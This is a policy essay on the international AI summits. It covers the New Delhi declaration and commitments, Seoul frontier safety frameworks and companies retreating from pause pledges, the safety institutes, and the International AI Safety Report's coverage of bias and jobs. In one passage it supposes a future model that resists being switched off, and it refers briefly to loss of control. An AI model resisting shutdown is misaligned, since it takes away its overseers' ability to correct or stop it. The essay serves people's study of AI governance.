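In Paris, governments reaffirmed their commitment to the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the United Nations or use the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "environment". It still mentions AI's demand for energy, but as a reason to build more efficient systems.

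Two of the working groups' names also changed in the declaration, where "Safe and trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "inclusion for social empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". It is unclear whether American diplomats asked for either change, but both fit what Vice-President JD Vance had said in Paris.

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. Its complaints in Paris were about global governance and national security, but the New Delhi text is vaguer about governance and has only one general sentence on the security of AI systems. By those standards, Britain should have refused again. Ministers may have decided that refusing such an undemanding text was not worth a quarrel with India. Signing was also easier once Washington had agreed, which gives some support to people who suspected in Paris that Britain was following the American lead.

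The long list of endorsers is therefore weak evidence of agreement about AI. By September 2026, Germany, Canada, Norway, Australia and several other endorsers had signed a separate call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They evidently wanted more than the New Delhi text contained, but the United States would not have endorsed a stronger one.

### What the companies promised

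On 19 February the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They bring together the large international developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

The first is to study how people use AI. By the next summit, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated figures that governments can use in policy on jobs, skills and productivity. *The Big Picture*, an account by the consultancy The Asia Group, expects companies to report their progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under the G7.

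This commitment could help both agendas, since job loss is a concern they share. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomes the use of such data as a step towards accountability, though it wrongly says that the declaration emphasises transparency and usage data. However, the companies will choose what to publish, and data from a chatbot can't show how an employer's scheduling software treats its staff.

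The second commitment is to test models in more languages and local settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called it the first of its kind and a result of years of research and advocacy, but noted that it is not binding. The commitment mainly serves people who already get worse or wrong answers because they don't write in English. It might also help with catastrophic risks, because a model that refuses to help make a weapon in English may refuse less reliably in a language its developers have hardly tested. To find such failures, companies would have to test their safeguards in each language as well as the quality of ordinary answers.

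The word "frontier" in the name therefore describes the companies, not the risks. In Seoul, frontier companies had agreed to write safety frameworks for their most capable systems. In New Delhi, they agreed to measure how people use those systems and how well the systems work in different languages. This is useful, and some of it was in their commercial interest anyway, since a company that wants customers in India needs a model that works in Indian languages.

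### Who set the programme

The Indian government said it wanted to "democratize AI". Before the summit opened, Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, tested that claim by sorting the summit's 793 public events by organiser. He found that central and state government bodies were involved in organising about 40% of them and that multinational companies and industry associations ran another 35%, leaving about a quarter for everybody else.

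Gupta also did what he called a rough keyword analysis. "Innovation", "growth", "productivity" and similar words appeared throughout the agenda, while "human rights", "accountability", "surveillance", "bias", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries. Company heads had their own roundtable and leaders had a plenary, but trade unionists, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no session of similar rank.

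Gupta's mapping is good evidence of who controlled the programme but weaker evidence of what people discussed, because he counted organisers and read titles, and published the results on 15 February, the day before the summit opened. A session organised by a state IT department could still have dealt with wrongful cuts to welfare. Gupta gives no figure for the share of sessions on rights, labour or accountability, so the often-repeated point that these subjects got little time rests on judgement.

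Later accounts mostly support that judgement. *India AI Summit*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, found that job displacement, algorithmic bias, exclusion from welfare and poor conditions for data workers were "either marginal or absent" from more than 500 sessions. "Marginal" is more accurate than "absent", because a panel on the first day discussed women's lived experience and invisible labour, with speakers from the Gates Foundation, Microsoft Research and Karya, according to CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *AI IMPACT SUMMIT 2026* also lists a session the next day on how governance could build "safety, trust, and accountability".

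These sessions were much less prominent than the leaders' events. According to Alanoca and Okolo, Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, complained that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. She spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. She also pointed out that the summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

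New Delhi was the most open of the four summits to the public, but it did badly on the second test, the seats and time given to present harms. Ordinary people could visit the exhibition, which they could not have done at Bletchley Park. But admitting hundreds of thousands of visitors did not give unions or rights groups any say over the agenda. A coalition of digital rights groups said that the summit had not meaningfully used the recommendations of grassroots organisations, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

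Some campaigners doubted that the effort was worthwhile. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, an essay for the summit, asks "Should we even engage?" and argues that campaigns against the AI industry have most force at national and local level. AI Now had experience of the summits, having sent people to Bletchley Park and Paris.

### Where the frontier risks went

Safety researchers had a working group and some workshops, but frontier risks were not a main topic for the leaders. The declaration bears out Cyrus Hodes's fear that safety was disappearing from the summits' agendas. Alanoca and Okolo, who are mainly concerned with AI's effects on society, likewise saw New Delhi as continuing the move from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions.

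Others welcomed the change. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. "Theoretical" was already a poor description by February 2026, because weapons-related tests of AI models had led several companies to add safeguards the year before.

The best attempt to join the two agendas was probably a conference on 17 February, an official satellite event of the summit. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI February 17 Agenda* lists workshops on leadership in AI safety and security and on what safety means in different places. The next round included workshops on accountability for AI systems and on privacy and transparency. One person could therefore attend sessions on both agendas in one day, which was rarely possible at the summits themselves. A schedule can't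 show whether the two groups reached any agreement, and the event could not bind any government.

### Is access a matter of justice?

India's case for its choice of subject deserves more weight than most critics gave it. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported that in Paris, the year before, Narendra Modi had spoken of the need not to leave the global South behind, including his own 1.4 billion citizens. In New Delhi, governments agreed that all countries need affordable AI resources to "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". The Future of Privacy Forum went further, describing AI as a chance for developing countries to leapfrog the usual path of development, because systems that handle speech and many languages can reach large numbers of people.

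This position rests on an argument about justice. If AI can help a village clinic diagnose tuberculosis, people who can't use it are worse off, even though no AI system has harmed them. Rich countries already have the computing power and the companies. A summit that only discusses how to restrain AI mostly deals with problems that arise once people have access, and leaves the existing distribution unchanged. On this view, the first two agendas both reflect the concerns of people who already have the technology.

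That last step goes too far. Gupta points out that India's AI policy documents leave out the use of AI in policing and welfare, where he thinks wrongful detention and the denial of food rations are serious risks. The people who most need better public services are also the most exposed to bad automated decisions. A voice assistant may help a widow in Bihar apply for her rations, and she may then lose them because of a fraud score. She needs a right of appeal as well as access to AI, and the declaration covers only access. Catastrophic risks aren't confined to rich countries either, since a pandemic would probably kill more people where hospitals are weakest.

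"Democratise" also has two meanings. The charter on democratic diffusion is about spreading resources so that more countries can build and use AI. Alanoca and Okolo want the word to mean a share of power and value, with real accountability. India did well on the first meaning, at least in ambition. On the second, it moved some influence from Western governments to its own, but companies kept theirs. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration, and a host competing for that much money has a strong reason not to embarrass investors.

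### Geneva and the calls to slow down

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its delegate for the event is Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN. The Swiss Federal Council puts the cost at about six million francs and has said that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes.

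Swiss officials have so far been clearer about rights and access than about catastrophic risks. Speaking for a coalition of about forty countries at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, the minister Albert Rösti said AI governance must be "firmly anchored" in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation, La Télé reported. He also said Switzerland wanted the participation of developing countries to be a theme in Geneva. The published priorities include "safe use" but do not mention weapons or loss of control.

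Campaigners on present harms will be near the Geneva summit in 2027. The participatory AI symposium PAIRS and the UN telecommunication agency's AI for Good event will both take place alongside it, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Alanoca and Okolo are wary of AI for Good, where almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies. They also want help with visas and travel, since Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world.

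Frontier risks became a top political concern again after the Swiss set their priorities in August. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to slow the pace of frontier development, and other major developers supported him. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that policymakers' reactions were mixed. On 22 September the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, issued the call for mandatory testing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and check compliance. They wanted every region to have access to the expertise needed to judge the technology, so a text about frontier AI kept some of New Delhi's concern for access.

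India did not sign the September call, nor did the United States, China, Britain or France. France then held its own meeting on 9 November, where six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. At the meeting, President Emmanuel Macron spoke of "real risks to our collective security", a phrase that would not have suited the summit he had hosted 21 months earlier.

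Neither text came out of the summit series, and the calls to slow down are not on the announced agenda for Geneva. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss communications office's page on the event, still did not mention them in late November. The Swiss senator Baptiste Hurni would like the summit to address the dangers of weak regulation. In *IA*, a newspaper column from September, Hurni (2026) argued that Switzerland has a decisive part to play as host. The government has left room for this topic by describing its two priorities as open enough to accommodate new developments. It also plans preparatory events for governments, companies and civil society, where supporters of a slowdown could make their case before June.

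## Which summit promises were kept?

The clearest results are on catastrophic risks. Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published the safety frameworks they promised, and California and the European Union have since made parts of this practice law. But four of the leading companies have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. The initiatives launched in Paris on public interest AI, the environment and work came with fewer verifiable promises. The largest initiative had attracted more than $400 million by July 2026 and made its first grants, totaling $3.2 million, that June.

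### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, with sixteen signatories. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy the model at all. By the Paris summit in February 2025, each company had to publish a framework showing how it was doing this.

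The frameworks only had to deal with severe risks, and the commitments do not mention discrimination or privacy. The commitments come closest to present harms in a separate list of good practices, where the companies promised to give users ways to recognise AI-made images and audio, and to research "societal risks". The companies could also change their approaches, as long as they published their reasons.

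Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The summit therefore prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks.

### Who published a framework

The UK government added companies that joined later to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, lists what each signatory has published. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page showed the following.

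| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something related published (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Nothing published (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

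*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories as having failed, which must include IBM and Samsung, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Bengio and colleagues also give a figure of twelve, but theirs counts companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral had still not published a framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said that it releases its models' weights, so customers can build in their own safety controls. It added that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk. Campaigners on both agendas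 would agree with the second point. But Mistral's defence doesn't explain why it hasn't published the framework it promised, and the case for publishing one is stronger when a company can't recall its model after release.

### What reviewers found in the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve documents on every criterion would have scored 54%. That is a fairer benchmark than 100%, because at least one company has already written each of those practices into its framework.

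The companies agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Yet all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Instead of safeguards against loss of control, most described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

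These scores rate companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors, who had complained in Paris that the summit was neglecting safety.

The choice of criteria may also have counted against Cohere, which finished last in a review designed for catastrophic risks. Cohere did more than most signatories to bring present harms into its framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists discrimination among the risks covered by only two of the twelve frameworks. Cohere's covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination "at-scale".

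The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers were not much more favorable in July 2026. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI a D and Mistral an F. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Both reviews put Anthropic first, but they rest on similar views about what a good company would do.

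*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is also hard to know whether companies follow their own frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. Anthropic has said in a Future of Life Institute survey that most of its policies are fully in place, but this is self-reported.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

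Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without details of its safety testing. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of violating its international pledges. They wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment. The campaign group PauseAI UK had organised the letter, and its members had emailed their MPs asking them to sign.

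A Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Time* magazine that the company had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said it had given the institute access only after the release.

Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on how strictly one reads them. The companies agreed to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly but set no deadline. They also agreed to consider outside tests "as appropriate", for example by their home governments, which for Google means the American government. The late access is harder to reconcile with the Bletchley Park agreement, in which Google DeepMind backed a plan for governments to test models before release. That agreement was not binding either, and other developers had also been slow to act on it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites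 an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the early access they had agreed to.

The parliamentarians therefore had a good case that Google had ignored the purpose of its promises, and a weaker one that it had broken the wording of the Seoul text. They included Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The two probably worry about different risks from AI, but both could object when a company promised openness and then released a model without its test results.

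### The promise to stop

The most demanding part of the commitments was the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below the thresholds. Some companies never fully included this promise in their frameworks. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, mainly because of competition. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because it would then have to pay for costly safeguards or stop work.

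Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on overall risk every three to six months. Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's honesty to a pledge it would not have honoured. They hoped other firms would copy the risk reports, but worried that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July, the Future of Life Institute was reporting that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some of the companies had made theirs depend on what competitors do.

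Anthropic followed the procedure for changes that the companies had agreed in Seoul by publishing its reasons, but it gave up the most important commitment they had made there. A company loses less by stopping if its rivals have to stop too, but the joint promise couldn't force them to, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed it and nobody could penalise the companies that had.

### From promises to law

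Some legislators have dealt with part of the enforcement problem. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours.

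The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. The code requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Mistral has published no framework, but as a signatory it should have one to show the AI Office.

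Williams and Freund call the company frameworks a foundation for all three laws. This is the best evidence that a summit promise led to legal duties, though the first frameworks came before the Seoul summit. The summit helped spread the practice from three companies to twelve, which made it harder for the industry to tell legislators that frameworks were impractical.

The laws do not restore the promise to pause. Under SB 53, each developer must write and follow its own framework, so a company that no longer promises to pause can't be fined for failing to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so a regulator may not be able to enforce the pledges in its better-known policy.

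### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. One sentence in the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, upset rights groups: "It will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would instead work on "the most serious risks", with a new team on criminal misuse.

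Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". In November 2023, Matt Clifford had told MPs that the institute's staff gave a presentation on bias and social harms at Bletchley Park. Kyle's claim can be true only if the institute was already doing little work on bias when he renamed it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory because frontier models have security weaknesses.

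The institute kept some present harms on its agenda. In a letter to a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) listed fraud and child sexual abuse, for which people already use AI, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control also stayed on the agenda. In a 24 February statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute dropped discrimination, which is more likely to be caused by an employer, a lender or a government department than by a criminal.

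The American institute also lost the word "safety" from its name. CSIS heard rumours of the change in Paris, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments at Seoul had wanted to expand the international network of safety institutes. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The two national bodies still matter for catastrophic risks, and the Future of Life Institute cites them as examples of bodies that companies should tell about dangerous capabilities.

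A country can have an institute without being able to check what companies do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

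### What became of the Paris launches

#### Public interest AI

Current AI, the foundation for public interest AI, is the easiest Paris launch to follow because it came with a funding figure. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million on 11 February from the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google. The aim was $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*.

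Seventeen months later, total commitments were still only a little over $400 million, about a sixth of the target. France had put in €100 million of that. The foundation made its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That is less than 1% of the money committed. The foundation's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, answered that "scale is not always the measure".

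Besides making grants, the foundation worked with the Indian government's language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July it launched an open-source chatbot that ten organisations had built in seven weeks. So France kept its promise to create the foundation, but most of the benefits are still to come.

The foundation's work has more to do with access to AI than with present harms. The grants pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages and for tools that keep Indigenous people's data in their own territory, so that it isn't taken without their consent. Some of the money also goes to tools for auditing AI systems, which could help someone show that a risk score was unfair.

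#### The environment and work

The other two launches are much harder to judge. CSIS found no substantial commitments on the environment in the Paris outcome. The founding document of the coalition for sustainable AI is not binding and sets no sum or target, so a member can hardly fail to meet it. The pledge on trustworthy AI at work has a similar weakness, and nobody appears to have reviewed it as SaferAI reviewed the company frameworks. By late 2026 there was no clear public record of either initiative spending money, or of an employer changing how it used AI because of the pledge.

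This lack of scrutiny is itself a finding. The commitments had a deadline and a list of signatories, so several organisations noticed when Mistral failed to publish its framework. A warehouse worker whose employer had signed the Paris pledge would find it much harder to show a breach.

### Why the results differ

One practical explanation is that only a few companies build frontier models, so two governments could get sixteen of them to sign one text. Far more organisations cause present harms, and many countries already have equality, employment and data protection laws that apply to them. On this view, a rejected job applicant needs someone to enforce those laws, and another international pledge would add little.

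This explains fairly well why nobody wrote a Seoul-style text for welfare software, but not why the frontier companies promised so little about discrimination by their own models. Cohere and NVIDIA addressed discrimination in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers on both catastrophic risks and current harms, such as weak protection of users' privacy, so a short list of companies makes both easier to check. At Bletchley Park, the British institute had already demonstrated class bias in a chatbot, and governments could have asked the same sixteen companies to test for it.

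Existing law also offers less protection than this explanation implies, because it helps people who know that software affected a decision and can afford to challenge it. The Netherlands had data protection and equality law throughout the childcare benefits scandal, and the tax authority still pursued innocent parents for years. Even a small group of companies may not keep its word. Eight of the twenty published no proper framework, and the leading companies cited one another as a reason to retreat from their commitments.

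Two other differences probably mattered more. The first is that ministers at Seoul were asking private companies to accept limits, whereas a serious promise on present harms would also have covered the ministers' own benefits offices and police forces.

The second is what each side had ready to propose. Safety researchers and companies could offer governments a model document that three firms already used, and weapons and cyberattacks fell within the work of existing security agencies. Campaigners on present harms mostly wanted legislation, such as a bill on algorithms at work or compulsory independent testing. A summit can't pass laws, and in Paris the governments that might have promised to pass them at home were talking about cutting red tape.

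## Why did bias enter the International AI Safety Report and then leave it?

The summits also produced evidence, chiefly the International AI Safety Report. The report had a chapter on bias in its May 2024 draft and January 2025 edition because it set out to cover the full range of risks from general-purpose AI. The February 2026 edition dropped the chapter when it narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The reasons for this are sensible in a report with limited space, but they would also have allowed bias to stay, and the 2026 edition kept chapters on jobs and deepfakes. The 2024 and 2025 texts therefore do better than the 2026 edition on the third test, whether a forum's evidence covers both agendas.

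### Who decides what goes in

After governments backed the report at Bletchley Park, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He also sits on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a UK government notice about the project.

The chair has the final decision on the first report's scope, writers and wording, under the rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Governments nominate an advisory panel, which should meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can put their view in a footnote or an appendix.

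One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to object in 2024. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the draft for the Seoul summit, records his objections. He found the tone too negative and called it a "significant omission" that the report had nothing on human rights assessments, which can reduce risks before anyone builds or uses an AI system.

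Under these rules, a government that dislikes a chapter in the report can only complain, whereas it can refuse to sign a summit declaration until the host removes a sentence it dislikes. This helps explain how the January 2025 edition could have long chapters on both bias and loss of control, while governments mentioned neither in the statement they agreed in Paris two weeks later.

#### The contributors

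The 2024 draft involved 75 experts, the 2025 edition 96, and the 2026 edition over 100. They came from both research traditions. The writers in 2024 and 2025 included Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems for discrimination, and Chinasa Okolo, who later criticised the summits for moving away from governance. The senior advisers included Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who have mostly worked on AI's effects on rights and democracy, and Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton joined them for the 2025 edition.

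All four of these advisers stayed for 2026, but Raji and Okolo are not listed as writers. Neither is Emma Strubell, who is known for research on AI's energy use and helped write the 2025 edition. The new writers included Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has studied the divide between the two fields. The writers may have changed simply because the subjects did, since a report without a chapter on the environment has less need for an expert on energy use.

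Bengio kept companies out of the 2024 draft to avoid conflicts of interest, and took advice from only a few civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. He opened the review of the two full editions to companies and a wider range of groups. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on both editions, as did the Mozilla Foundation, which had signed the open letter before Bletchley Park. Neither edition lists a trade union among its reviewers, although both have a chapter on jobs.

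The United States left the panel before the 2026 edition. An official from the US Commerce Department had served on it for the 2024 draft and the 2025 edition. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), a short paper on technical safeguards published in November 2025, still listed 30 countries. The 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, listed nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, but none from the United States.

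### One list for both agendas

All three texts use the same three classes of risk. *Malicious use* is the use of AI to do harm on purpose. *Malfunctions* are harms that nobody intended, such as false medical advice. *Systemic risks* come from the widespread use of AI, so they can occur without any single model failing.

The table shows which risks had a chapter of their own.

| Class | Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
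|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, including scams and deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malfunctions | Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
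| Systemic risks | Jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic risks | Gap between countries in AI development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic risks | Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic risks | Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic risks | Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

The classes sort risks by how the harm comes about, regardless of how large it is or when it might happen. A model that marks down job applicants because of their names and a future model that resists being switched off both count as malfunctions, because usually nobody wanted either result. Jobs and biological weapons are in different classes, but in the 2025 report their chapters followed much the same plan: a summary, the evidence, recent changes, the gaps in research and the hard choices for governments. The report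 could therefore cover both agendas without ranking them by importance.

But the classes don't help a minister decide what to do first, and they can split one person's problem across chapters. If an employer uses a chatbot to screen applicants and it unfairly rejects someone, the relevant research could be in the chapter on bias, jobs or privacy.

Bias entered the report because the project defined its subject by type of AI rather than by type of risk. In its rules, the British government asked for reports that were "comprehensive" about the risks of whatever AI systems were in scope. Bengio limited the scope to general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. These are often biased, so bias belonged in the report. The Bletchley Park summit had instead started from particular risks and left bias to other meetings.

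In 2024 Bengio expected the report to become broader still. He wrote in a closing note to the draft that the next version would cover the environment in more detail, and that he also wanted more on the global "AI divide". The 2025 report had a chapter on each topic, but the 2026 report dropped those chapters.

Even the broader editions cover only some present harms, because they leave out the risks of "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task. Bengio acknowledged in 2024 that narrow AI could lead to biased hiring and harmful medical advice, and said it was left out partly because there was little time to write the report. The chapters on bias are a partial exception, since they cite research on facial recognition and on software that predicts reoffending. But the editions contain little about the kind of software involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

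### What the 2025 edition found on bias

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists biased output among the harms of general-purpose AI that are "already well established", together with scams, deepfake sexual images and violations of privacy.

#### Where bias comes from

The chapter describes nine sources of bias, from data collection to user feedback on the finished product. Training data is mostly in English and reflects Western cultures, so a model learns less about everyone else. Data labelers may mark poorer people's speech as unprofessional. Old hiring records can pass on an employer's past preferences. Developers can also add bias at a late stage, for example by releasing an English-only model in a country where people speak several languages, or by testing it only with American questions.

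Researchers found that image generators followed crude stereotypes, drawing pilots as men and hairdressers as women. The generators also showed too many white people in all but a few roles, the exceptions including pastor and rapper. Models that screened CVs often favoured white women's names over Black women's names, though in some studies Black or Hispanic men did worst.

Newer research had found less obvious forms of bias. For example, language models respond differently to people who write in African American English than to those who write in standard American English. A model can therefore treat people differently by race without being told their race, so removing race from an application would not solve the problem.

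The research also had large gaps. Studies at a leading conference on fairness in 2023 were twice as likely to cover race and gender as age. Researchers had done little work on caste or tribe, and their evidence on people who face several kinds of discrimination at once was inconclusive.

#### Why it is hard to fix

To reduce bias, developers can rebalance the training data, change the training process or filter what the model produces. Many companies combine these methods, but each has limits. Companies often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters with similar backgrounds can pass on their biases to the model. Google's Gemini produced inaccurate pictures, such as ethnically diverse German soldiers in the Second World War, possibly because of an attempt to make images of people more varied.

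The report also cites a mathematical difficulty, an "impossibility theorem" which suggests that a system can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. To see why, suppose a benefits office uses software to look for fraud in two groups of 100 people. Group A has 20 fraudsters and Group B has 10.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 20 | 10 |
| Honest people | 80 | 90 |
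| People the software flags | 20 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 10 | 5 |
| Honest people flagged | 10 (12.5%) | 5 (5.6%) |

The software treats the groups equally by two measures, since it catches half of the fraudsters in each and half of its flags in each are correct. But it is more than twice as likely to falsely accuse an honest person in Group A as one in Group B. As long as the groups have different rates of fraud and the software falsely accuses some people, the office can't make all three measures equal.

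This does not justify doing nothing. The International AI Safety Report also cites researchers who found that developers can largely satisfy several definitions of fairness, often without losing much accuracy. But someone still has to decide which mistakes matter most, and that choice is as much political as technical. Under the rules, the report could explain the choice to governments but could not recommend an answer.

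### What the writers found about jobs

#### The 2025 edition

Both full editions cite an estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. "Affect" here means that AI could do or help with some of the tasks in a job, which could lead to higher pay, lower pay or job loss.

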